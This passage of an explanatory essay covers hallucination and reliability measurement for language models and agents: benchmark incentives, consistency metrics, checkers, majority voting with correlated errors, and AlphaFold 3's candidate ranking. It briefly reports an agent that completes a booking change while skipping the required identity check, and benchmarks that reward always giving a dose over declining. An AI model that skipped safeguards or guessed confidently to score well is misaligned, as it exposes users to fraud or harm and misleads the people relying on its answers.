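A revised version appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that evaluations don't cause hallucinations directly. The 2025 paper argues from incentives and does not train models under both scoring rules to compare them. Developers can also penalise wrong answers in their own training, however public benchmarks score them. Still, the incentive exists, and not only in the well-known benchmarks. The cefepime study counted a refusal as disagreement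 with the literature, so a developer who wanted a high score on it would make the chatbot always recommend a dose.

### What is provable in the limit

Another line of theory concerns what an algorithm could achieve with an endless supply of examples. An adversary secretly picks a "language" from a known collection. A language here is any infinite set of strings. At each step the adversary reveals a new string from the language, and the algorithm must produce a string that the adversary has not yet shown. The output is correct if it belongs to the language.

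For example, the collection might contain, for every whole number, the set of its multiples. Suppose the adversary has picked the multiples of 4 and first reveals 12. The algorithm can answer with 24, 36, 48 and so on, because any set in the collection that contains 12 also contains every multiple of 12. It never makes a mistake and doesn't need to identify 4 as the secret number, but it produces at most a third of the language.

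Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in 2024 that for any countable collection of languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some algorithm makes only finitely many errors. All the languages that computer programs can define form such a collection. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, studied what happens when errors may continue forever at a limited rate. For every rate above zero, they found an uncountable collection for which that is the lowest long-run error rate any algorithm can achieve. For another collection, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below 100%.

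The algorithm is also limited in breadth, the share of the language that it eventually produces. For countable collections, an algorithm can always produce at least half of the language, and no algorithm can guarantee more because the adversary's examples may use up the other half. For one uncountable collection, however, an algorithm can stop making errors only if it produces a vanishing share of the language, and permitting more errors doesn't increase that share.

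These theorems are evidence against the idea that learning from examples must always lead to endless hallucination, but they are little help in judging a chatbot. Although the algorithm makes only finitely many errors, the number may depend on the language and on the order of the examples, so a user never knows whether the last error has happened. The algorithm may also output any correct string, whereas a chatbot has to answer the question it was asked.

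### Which errors classifiers share

Because the 2025 bound links generation to classification, anything that makes valid answers hard to recognise also makes them hard to generate. Kalai and colleagues list several causes of this difficulty, and most have close parallels in a deterministic classifier. The classifier examples below are invented, except for the circular region.

| Cause | In a generative model | In a deterministic classifier |
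|---|---|---|
| The data lack the fact | Invented birthday | Guess about an allergy that no record predicts |
| The model doesn't suit the task | Wrong count of the letters in a word | Straight line used to separate a circular region |
| Use differs from training | Wrong answer to a trick question about a pound of feathers | Model trained on adults and used on children |
| The data contain errors | Repeated conspiracy theory | Wrong labels learned as right |

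Some of these causes of error can be reduced by using a better model, as letter counting shows. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

A deterministic model that predicts a single number can interpolate between correct answers, as a generative model can, although a classifier cannot because it has to choose from a list of labels. Suppose half of a group of similar patients need a dose every 8 hours and half every 12. A predictor trained to minimise squared error will predict 10 hours for all of them, which is wrong for every patient. A generative model that had learned the distribution well would output 8 or 12, and be right about half the time.

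The size and detail of the output matter more than the sampling. A classifier that decides whether a patient needs cefepime can be wrong in only one way. A chatbot that writes a regimen can get the dose, the interval, the infusion rate or a reference wrong, and the rest of the text may make the error look well founded. Rathkopf suggests that generative models often capture local patterns better than long-range ones, so each part of an output can look right even when the whole does not make sense.

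### Repairing a learned fault

After the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike's engineers could find the mismatch in the code, correct it, test the correction and explain why the crash would not recur. When a language model gives a false answer, its developers usually can't find a line of code to correct, because a single parameter may have no meaning on its own. They can train the model on the right answer, but this changes parameters that many other answers also depend on. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which training on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them.

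Fixing a bug in ordinary software can also break other things, but programmers can usually see which parts of the program use the line they changed and test those again. A developer who has retrained a model has no comparable way to tell which other answers may have changed, and retesting the question the model got wrong shows little about the rest.

When a birthday is missing from the training data, there is no faulty parameter to find. The developer has to supply the date, and Kalai and Vempala suggest letting the model consult a database of facts as it writes. An engineer can correct an entry in that database without changing the model, though the model may still misread or ignore the entry.

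Deep classifiers, including deterministic ones, are just as hard to repair as generative models. A hospital that replaced a chatbot with such a classifier would have fewer kinds of errors to look for, but no better way to trace an error to its source.

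## Measuring reliability when outputs vary

To measure a failure rate, testers have to decide whether each output is a failure. Software engineers call a method for deciding this a test oracle. The decision is easy with a primality test, because a number is either prime or it isn't. But if a chatbot answers the same cefepime request 20 times, it may produce 20 different texts, several of them acceptable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes correctness in systems built on language models as often "distributional rather than point-valued". A test therefore has to allow legitimate variation and still catch errors.

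Engineers often treat the gap between actual and expected output as a random variable that follows a familiar distribution. In *Developing a Grounded View of AI*, Mao and Hong (2025) argue that this is unjustified for AI, because nobody can define the expected output in advance for most real inputs. They are right that a chatbot's error is not a number like the error of a laboratory assay. But measuring a failure rate requires only a pass or fail verdict on each output, and a grader can often give one after reading the output, as a teacher can mark an essay without first writing an ideal one. The measured rate then depends on how the grader decides.

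### Ways to judge an output

The simplest way to measure reliability is to compare the output with a stored answer. GAIA is a set of questions that require an AI agent to browse the web, work with files and reason in several steps. A program checks whether the agent's final answer matches the stored one, apart from formatting. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. Conversations there can go well in many different ways, so a program ignores the wording and checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state.

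This comparison misses anything that leaves no trace in the database. Rabanser and colleagues describe an agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so the database is right, but anyone who guessed a reference could have made the same change. To catch this, testers have to examine the agent's steps as well as the result. Huo and colleagues report that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects cover requirements such as security, privacy and compliance with policy.

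Stored answers can also be wrong. Researchers dropped 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because some answer keys had the wrong passenger details and others expected the agent to cancel flights that the airline's own policy forbids it to cancel, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, scored 51.6% on all 50 tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports a score of 67.7% on the remaining 26. These figures imply a score of about 34% on the dropped tasks. Some of those tasks may have been harder, but on others an agent that followed the policy would have failed.

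Testers without a stored answer can check for properties that every acceptable output must have. For a continuous infusion, the hourly rate per kilogram times the patient's weight times 24 must equal the daily dose. In Hambrick and colleagues' study, a chatbot's answer for a toddler had an hourly rate ten times too high, which this check would have caught. The daily dose in the same answer was less than half the consensus dose, but the answer would have passed the check if the hourly rate had matched that daily dose.

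Testers can also compare outputs for related inputs, which software engineers call metamorphic testing. The recommended dose should stay the same if the doctor writes the boy's weight as 35,000 g instead of 35 kg. The tester doesn't need to know the right dose, but a model that always gives the same wrong dose will pass. The tester must also choose a relation that is true. In the formula behind the 2024 cefepime simulation, clearance rises with weight to the power 0.75, so doubling a child's weight raises clearance by only 68%. A tester who expected the dose to double too could reject correct answers.

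Pan and colleagues would also judge the reasoning, and they count a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure. That standard is fair for a doctor who reads the reasoning to check a dose, but too strict for one who only needs the correct dose. In both cases, a tester who sees a lucky answer has reason to suspect that the model may get the next patient's dose wrong.

### Errors in the grading

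No simple program can decide whether advice is clear, complete or suitable for the patient, so testers have a person or another model judge it. People often disagree, even with written criteria. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* by Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), two researchers used the same list of criteria to select papers for a literature review. Their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and 0.28 for 455 full papers. They were judging research papers rather than AI outputs, but graders of chatbot answers also apply written criteria to long texts.

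Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on most items. The team finally accepted 29 of the 455 papers. If each researcher had initially chosen 29, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that they agreed on about 91% of the papers but had only nine or ten choices in common. Two people grading a fairly reliable chatbot could agree on nearly all its answers and still disagree on most of the answers that either of them marks as failures.

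A second model can grade thousands of outputs for little money, but it may make the same errors as the first. If both were trained on the same outdated dosing table, the grader will mark the outdated dose as correct. Its grades can also vary between runs.

Testers can correct for a grader's errors if they know how often it makes them. Suppose that it passes a share s of good outputs and a share e of bad ones. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate m is

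m = p × s + (1 − p) × e

and therefore

p = (m − e) / (s − e)

If a grader passes 95% of good outputs (s) and 10% of bad ones (e), a system with a true success rate of 95% will score only 90.75%. Experts can estimate s and e by grading a sample themselves, but if failures are rare, a sample of ordinary size will contain too few bad outputs to estimate e well.

### Two systems that are right 90% of the time

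Suppose two systems differ in the same way as the two dosing programs described earlier. System A always fails on 10% of tasks and always succeeds on the others, while system B has a 10% chance of failing on each task. Both average 90% accuracy.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight runs | 90% | 99.999999% |
| Eight successes in eight runs | 90% | 43% |
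| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

If p is the chance of success on a task, the chance of k successes in a row is pᵏ. For B, the chance of eight in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%, on every task. For A, it is 100% on nine tasks in ten and 0% on the rest. Researchers call the average of pᵏ over all tasks pass^k, and they call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. According to The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, the best early agents succeeded in all eight runs on fewer than a quarter of τ-bench's retail tasks.

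Outcome consistency, as Rabanser and colleagues define it, is the mean of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. For A, p is always 1 or 0, and both give 1. For B, every task gives 0.8², or 0.64. A system that succeeded on every task half the time would score zero. The score is closely related to the chance that two runs on the same task get the same verdict:

p² + (1 − p)² = (1 + (2p − 1)²) / 2

Two runs of system B therefore agree on 82% of tasks.

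This measure depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues present their measures as independent of it. A mean of squares is never less than the square of the mean, so a system with average accuracy a must score at least (2a − 1)². At 90% accuracy the minimum is 0.64, so B is as inconsistent as a system with that accuracy can be. At 50% accuracy the minimum is zero. A system that succeeds only 10% of the time also scores at least 0.64, because most of its runs have the same result, failure.

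The score also depends on how the test is run. With K runs per task, the expected score is too high by the average of 4p(1 − p)/K, so five runs of B would give about 0.71 instead of 0.64. An unreliable grader can lower a good system's score. If a system is always right but the grader randomly rejects one good output in 20, its measured consistency falls to 0.81 and its measured chance of passing eight times in a row falls to 66%.

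Rabanser and colleagues find a system like A "far more manageable". An airline that knows its agent cannot handle group bookings can send them all to its staff. With a system like B, the airline might approve a refund for one customer and refuse it to another whose case is identical. But A is easier to manage only if somebody knows where it fails. B is better for a programmer who can test the generated code automatically and try again, because two attempts solve 99% of tasks with B but still only 90% with A.

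A doctor's choice between A and B depends on how much harm one error does. Suppose each system recommends a dose for every patient on eight consecutive days. With A, the same 10% of patients get the wrong dose every day. With B, 57% get at least one wrong dose, but only about one patient in 200 gets more than three. The total number of wrong doses is the same on average. If patients normally recover from a single wrong dose, B is safer, but if one wrong dose can kill, A puts fewer people in danger.

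### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and the 26 remaining τ-bench airline tasks. Their protocol called for five runs of each task, with the temperature at zero wherever the provider allowed it, so that most of the variation would come from sources such as batch effects. They also reworded each task five times, made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked the agent after each task how confident it was.

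One study combined consistency, robustness and predictability into a single score and found that it had improved only slightly over 24 months, rising moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The study reports safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA gives results for all 15 agents. In the table, 1 is the best possible score.

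| Measure on GAIA | Least accurate agent (12.9%) | Most accurate agent (79.2%) | Range for all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.58–0.84 |
| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.66–1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.38–0.97 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.57–0.80 |
| Share of runs without a rule violation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |

The worst agent is as consistent as the best. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and they suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. Accuracy is also part of the explanation, because it limits how low a consistency score can be. An agent with 12.9% accuracy cannot score below 0.55, while one with 79.2% accuracy can score as low as 0.34. The stronger agent does better after adjusting for these minimums,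 since its score is 76% of the way from its minimum to 1, compared with 64% for the weaker agent. This adjustment applies only to outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues also compared the agents' actions, and found that agents chose similar types of action in each run but varied the order.

Rewording requests lowered accuracy more than failed tool calls did. When tool calls failed, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy. Some of the rewordings imitated hurried users, with typos and abbreviations such as "w/" for "with", and they would cut the most accurate agent's score from 79% to about 70%. The effect was smaller on τ-bench, perhaps because an agent that misreads a request there can take only a few different actions. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote the rewordings and was instructed to preserve all the information, but if it dropped a detail, any resulting error counted against the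 agent.

The table shows the calibration of the agents' stated confidence and also its discrimination, the probability that an agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that says "70%" after every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to find the failures. Recent models have become better calibrated on both benchmarks. Their discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the most accurate agent has the lowest score of all.

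Princeton University publishes more detailed τ-bench results for three of the models in *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* (79.5% accuracy), *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* (60.3%) and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* (20.5%). These accuracies correspond to 62, 47 and 16 successes in 78 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 runs would give them. The results therefore seem to come from three runs of each task, not five. With three runs, a task contributes 1 to outcome consistency if all the verdicts agree and 1/9 if they don't, so we can work out how many tasks had mixed results.

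| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs (of 78) | 62 | 47 | 16 |
| Tasks with mixed results (of 26) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Tasks failed in every run | 2 or 3 | 7 or 8 | 16 to 18 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Calibration | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Discrimination | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Runs with a rule violation | 5 | 4 | 50 |

If GPT-5.5 had the same 79.5% chance of success on every task, about 13 tasks would have had mixed results. Only five did, so GPT-5.5 is closer to system A than to system B. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, scores nearly as well for consistency, with seven mixed tasks, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. The difference is too small to show that either model is more consistent.

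Newer models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds are the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. On their scale, a medium violation scores 0.5 and a serious one scores 1, and the average for these three models was between 0.60 and 0.70. A language model made these judgments, which Rabanser and colleagues list as a limitation.

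They also acknowledge that two benchmarks cover few of the tasks agents do in practice, that connecting the models to tools in another way might give different results, and that their choice of measures is partly subjective. Since an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy, tests at temperature zero could overestimate how reliable it would be in use. An earlier draft contained an error in the calculation of outcome consistency, which matters when comparing versions of the results.

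### What a reliability claim has to state

Pan and colleagues propose managing AI reliability with the methods engineers use for other machines. Engineers first define the system, what counts as a failure, how severe each failure is, and the conditions of use. They then work out how each part could fail and the consequences, test the system before release, monitor it afterwards, and record every failure and its correction. Retraining a model or tightening its permissions counts as a repair.

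The programme covers four levels: single components, the agent's sequence of steps, the agent's conduct, and the organisation or network around it. Some failures cannot be attributed to a single component. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Pan and colleagues also ask companies to publish how much their systems are used, in miles, hours or tool calls. Ten reported incidents could mean a high or low failure rate, depending on how much the system was used.

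Rabanser and colleagues doubt that the usual definition of reliability can yet apply to AI agents. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may also receive any request, so there is no fixed distribution of inputs over which to calculate a failure rate. Its surroundings also keep changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore offer their measures as a provisional substitute while researchers develop a formal definition.

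This is a fair description of a general assistant, but ordinary software with many uses, such as a spreadsheet program, has no single failure rate for all its users either. A hospital that uses a chatbot for one task can define a failure and draw test cases from its own requests. For example, it might claim that the chatbot recommends no cefepime regimen, or one outside the range its pharmacists accept, for fewer than 2% of children on continuous filtration. By the 3/p rule, about 150 representative cases without a failure would support this claim at 95% confidence. Few hospitals treat that many of these children, but that would make a rule-based program just as hard to test.

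The claim must also identify the exact configuration, including the model version, instructions, tools and settings, because these can change the results substantially. On the harder version of CORE-Bench, in which agents try to reproduce published research from its code, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.22% with a program called CORE-Agent, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5* reports that the same model scored 77.78% with Claude Code, another program that lets a model use tools, at about half the cost. Princeton University's *HAL* page adds that researchers found grading errors when they scored some results by hand. The company that runs the model may also matter, and OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page compares providers on the same tasks with the same grading. Pan and colleagues recommend that developers document every change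 to the configuration and retest whatever it affects.

### Why more runs cannot replace more tasks

Suppose that testers draw T tasks at random from actual use and run each one K times. Let V be the variance of p between tasks, and W the average of p(1 − p), which is the variance between runs of the same task. The standard error of the measured accuracy is then

√(V/T + W/(T × K))

More runs reduce only the part that contains W. For system A, all the variation is between tasks, so V is 0.09 and W is zero. For system B, all the variation is between runs of the same task, so V is zero and W is 0.09.

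| Test | Total runs | Standard error for A (percentage points) | Standard error for B (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 tasks, once each | 26 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 26 tasks, 5 times each | 130 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| 26 tasks, 100 times each | 2,600 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| 130 tasks, once each | 130 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

A tester doesn't know beforehand whether a system is more like A or B. With 130 runs, using each on a different task gives the smallest error in either case.

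The same reasoning gives a standard error of about seven percentage points for GPT-5.5's results on τ-bench, so its success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%. Even a perfect record would prove little, because if a system like A always failed on 11% of tasks, there would be about a 5% chance that a test of 26 tasks included none of them. Its record would then stay perfect however often the testers repeated the runs.

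Testers need only two runs per task to measure consistency. The share of tasks on which the two runs disagree is an unbiased estimate of the average of 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success on a task. Subtracting twice that share from 1 gives an estimate of outcome consistency. With 130 runs, a tester could measure both accuracy and consistency on 65 tasks.

Running one task many times makes sense if users will often submit that exact request, such as a hospital's standard prompt for a common drug. By the 3/p rule, testers need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer that the prompt gives once in 1,000 runs. They should still count these runs as one task, and should do the same with rewordings of a request, as with questions made from a single template.

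## How checks around a model change its reliability

Operators can get more reliable answers from a model without changing it if they add a checker, a separate procedure that accepts, rejects or qualifies each output before anyone uses it. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and that the checker misses 5% of the wrong answers and rejects 2% of the right ones. Out of 10,000 answers, we would expect:

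| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Right answers | 8,820 | 180 | 9,000 |
| Total | 8,870 | 1,130 | 10,000 |

Users would receive 8,870 answers, of which 50 (0.56%) would be wrong. But 11.3% of requests would get no answer, including 180 that the model had answered correctly.

If e is the model's failure rate, m is the share of wrong answers that the checker misses, and r is the share of right answers that it rejects, then

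share of accepted answers that are wrong = em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − r))

For this share to fall to 1 in 10,000 with the same model, the checker could miss only about 0.088% of wrong answers, or one in 1,130. If the model were wrong 1% of the time, the checker could miss one in 103.

Testers would struggle to show that a checker is this good. By the 3/p rule, the checker would have to catch about 3,400 wrong answers in a row, and they would need about 34,000 of the model's answers to find that many. They could instead look for errors among 30,000 accepted answers, but this also takes about 34,000 answers from the model. Planting errors would be quicker, though planted errors may be easier to catch than the model's own.

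### Trying again after a rejection

An operator who doesn't want to leave 11.3% of requests unanswered might ask the model again after each rejection. The result depends on whether the model's errors repeat. System A from the previous section always fails on the same 10% of tasks, while system B has a 10% chance of failing on any task. The table is for a checker with an independent 5% chance of missing each wrong answer.

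| Attempts allowed | Wrong share of accepted answers, A | Wrong share of accepted answers, B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| Three | 1.56% | 0.56% |
| Until accepted | 10% | 0.56% |

On the tasks that A always gets wrong, every new attempt gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer. With enough attempts it will, so the checker provides no protection on these tasks. An operator who doesn't know which kind of system they have should limit the number of attempts and send any request that still fails the check to a person.

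### Checkers that never miss

For some properties, a checker can bring m to zero. A proof checker such as Lean's, if it has no bugs, never accepts an invalid proof, even from a model that is usually wrong. People must still check that the formal statement expresses what they meant, as with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Software can also enforce exact constraints, such as a maximum dose or a list of permitted intervals. It can reject finished answers that break the constraint, or it can use constrained decoding, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero while the model is writing and scales up the others. If a hospital permits only eight- and twelve-hour intervals, constrained decoding raises the probabilities of "8" and "12" in the earlier three-token example from 60.2% and 29.9% to 66.8% and 33.2%. The model can no longer write "6", so its answer will always be wrong for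 a patient who needs a dose every six hours.

Rejecting finished answers and blocking tokens one at a time can produce different results. Suppose that 55% of answers begin with "Give" and 45% with "Start", and that 10% of the first group and 90% of the second stay within the maximum dose. If the software rejects finished answers, only 12% of those it accepts begin with "Give". If it blocks tokens one at a time, it allows "Give", because some answers that begin that way are within the maximum, so 55% of answers still begin with it. The software then forces these answers into the few permitted continuations, to which the model had given little probability. Every answer stays within the maximum, but more of them may be bad for other reasons.

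An instruction in the prompt is not a constraint in this sense. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can enforce a prompt, and that penalising violations during training doesn't guarantee that the model will obey the rule. They add that with an external checker, the generator only makes proposals, and the operator needs separate rules for handling them. They favour generators with the constraints built in, such as flow-based models, which transform a single random draw deterministically. They consider a diffusion model hard to certify if it adds new randomness at each step and has its output corrected afterwards.

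This preference matters less when software can test the finished output exactly. A dose of 4,900 mg is below a limit of 5,000 mg however the model arrived at it. The argument is stronger for systems that take a series of actions, because a permitted action can leave no good action available later. For example, a checker that looks at one dose at a time could approve a large morning dose that uses up the daily maximum, and then have to refuse the evening dose.

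### Weaker checkers

Most requests have no formal statement to prove and no rule that separates every right answer from every wrong one, so operators have to use checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers.

| Checker | What acceptance shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | A statement that doesn't express what people meant |
| Exact constraint | The output obeys the rule | A wrong dose below the maximum |
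| Software tests | The program worked on the tested inputs | A fault on any other input |
| Confidence score | Outputs with similar scores were usually right | A confident error |
| Second model | The second model found no error | An error that both models make |
| Human reviewer | The reviewer found no error | An error that looks right, or takes too long to check |

Even a strong checker enforces only the property it tests. CrowdStrike's faulty rules passed because they matched a wrong definition in the checking program.

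A confidence score that barely separates wrong answers from right ones is a poor check. The most accurate agent on the GAIA benchmark produces scores like this.

A second model used as a checker may make the same errors as the first, as can happen when one model grades another. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used one model as a judge, treating its answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. Models less accurate than the judge were graded too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had given the same wrong answer. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company.

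A checker can lose most of its benefit if it shares the model's errors. Suppose that half of the wrong answers in the opening example come from an outdated dosing table that the checker also learned. If it misses all of these and 5% of the rest, its miss rate is 52.5%, and 5.6% of accepted answers are wrong instead of 0.56%. A second checker would help only if it made different mistakes. Two independent checkers that each miss 5% would together miss 0.25%, but Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together. The researchers therefore warn that engineers cannot calculate a system's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts.

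Human reviewers can miss a model's errors too, like the technician who followed an outdated procedure. A person who reviews answers after the automatic checker in the opening example would see one wrong answer in every 177, and so would get little practice at spotting errors.

### Five votes

Operators can also ask for several answers and take the majority. If five answers are independent and each is wrong 10% of the time, the probability that at least three are wrong is

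10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

so the majority is wrong in about 0.9% of cases.

Now suppose that half of the 10% is common-cause error, which all five answers share. In 5% of cases, all five are wrong together. In the other 95%, each is wrong independently with a probability of about 5.3%, so each answer's total error rate stays at 10%. The majority is then wrong in about 5.1% of cases. A thousand votes would only reduce this to 5%.

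Common-cause error also makes unanimous answers less trustworthy. If errors were independent, at most one in about 59,000 unanimous five-answer votes would be wrong, but with the common cause, 6.5% are wrong.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a general rule for majority votes between a right and a wrong answer. Let S be everything the voters have in common on a question, such as shared training data, and let p(S) be the probability that any one voter is right given S. Given S, the voters err independently. As the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that p(S) is below 1/2. In the example, p(S) is zero in 5% of cases, so the probability of a wrong majority can't fall below 5%. If shared influences lowered the voters' accuracy but never below 1/2, a large enough vote would still give the right answer.

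*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that when one model answers the same question repeatedly, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. In the earlier table of ten patients, a single answer was wrong 20% of the time on average. A vote of five fresh answers would be wrong 14.5% of the time, if any three wrong answers count as a wrong majority. More votes would bring this down towards 10%, because patient J always gets a wrong dose. If another patient's answers were wrong 60% of the time, five votes would raise the error rate for that patient to 68%.

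These figures are too pessimistic if the wrong answers differ from one another. For example, a correct answer given by 40% of runs can win the vote if six wrong answers get 10% each. This is why voting can work on mathematics problems that a model usually gets wrong. Voting helps less if most of the wrong runs make the same mistake, such as forgetting that a machine is filtering the patient's blood.

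### How often models share errors

Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve the problem, because their errors overlap too. Kim and colleagues looked at questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

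These comparisons assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one option is a common misconception, models with no particular similarity may still choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using the other models in their study to estimate how likely each wrong option was to be chosen. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. On their scale, 0 means no more shared errors than expected and 1 is the maximum.

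The researchers also looked for a way to predict which models would fail together. They collected answers to 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts and measured how much a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers when it compressed them together. Texts with common patterns compress well together. After correcting for how often each character occurred, the most similar pairs of models scored 0.167 for shared errors and the least similar scored 0.086. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. An operator could therefore use the compression test to choose models for a vote, although the association is modest and even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected.

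The correction for tempting answers helps show why models agree. It matters less to someone counting votes, because if every model chooses the same wrong option, the vote will be wrong whatever the reason for the agreement.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what shared errors do to a panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. There were 1,000 pairs of sentences, and the right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, γ, into a number of effective votes:

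effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

The panel of nine models, with γ = 0.391, had 2.2 effective votes. Its majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns. The best single model scored 71.8%, and on two other sets of sentences the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models agreed on 319 of the original pairs, and their shared answer was wrong for 29 of them (9.1%).

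A third of the pairs in this test were those people disagreed on most, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. The panel also did better than its members' average of 67.5%, so voting can still help someone who doesn't know which model is best. And the number of effective votes does not determine the error rate by itself. *Odds Law* shows that correlated voters can still approach the right answer if each is more likely right than wrong on every question.

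Multiple-choice questions on Colombian law gave a similar result in October 2026. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so choosing better among their answers could have raised accuracy substantially. The failure of a majority vote doesn't establish the benchmark report's conclusion that no method could do this without an answer key. In *Score × Decoder* (2026), a model scored candidate answers for correctness, and weighting votes by those scores raised accuracy from 69.8% to about 75% or 87%, depending on the scorer.

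Forecasts show even higher correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. By Kohli's formula, the three models would have about 1.2 effective votes. However, perfect forecasters would also have highly correlated errors, since the same unlikely events would surprise all of them. The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, which suggests that unlikely events don't fully explain the correlations between the models.

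Some researchers are more optimistic. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that agreement between different models can pick out correct reasoning better than a process reward model, a model trained to score each step. According to the paper, this works only if the models' errors are not strongly correlated. An operator can check this beforehand on questions with known answers.

### AlphaFold 3 ranks its candidates

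The calculations so far represent the checker with a number. Rathkopf describes two scientific systems in which researchers built checks from what they knew about proteins and weather.

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and of the molecules that attach to them. AlphaFold 2 produced a single estimate, but AlphaFold 3 is a diffusion model that samples from a distribution of structures. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler et al., 2024) reports that this change introduced hallucinations. The model may invent a neat, compact shape for intrinsically disordered regions, which are parts of many proteins that have no stable shape.

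The developers first added structures predicted by an older model, AlphaFold-Multimer, to the training data. That model usually represents disordered regions as long, loose loops, so training on its predictions greatly reduced the hallucinations but did not eliminate them.

AlphaFold 3 then filters its output. It normally generates 25 candidates, five from each of five random seeds, ranks them, and gives the user the one with the highest rank. One part of the network, the confidence head, estimates how accurate each candidate is. The developers trained it on the differences between the model's predictions and structures from experiments. The ranking combines these estimates with rules based on chemistry. A candidate loses points if its atoms overlap, and gains points if more of its surface is exposed to the surrounding fluid, as disordered regions usually are.

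AlphaFold 3 then gives the area around each atom in this structure a confidence score from 0 to 100. Hallucinated regions typically get very low scores. Users need to check these scores because hallucinated regions can lack the ribbon-like appearance that disordered regions had in AlphaFold 2's output.

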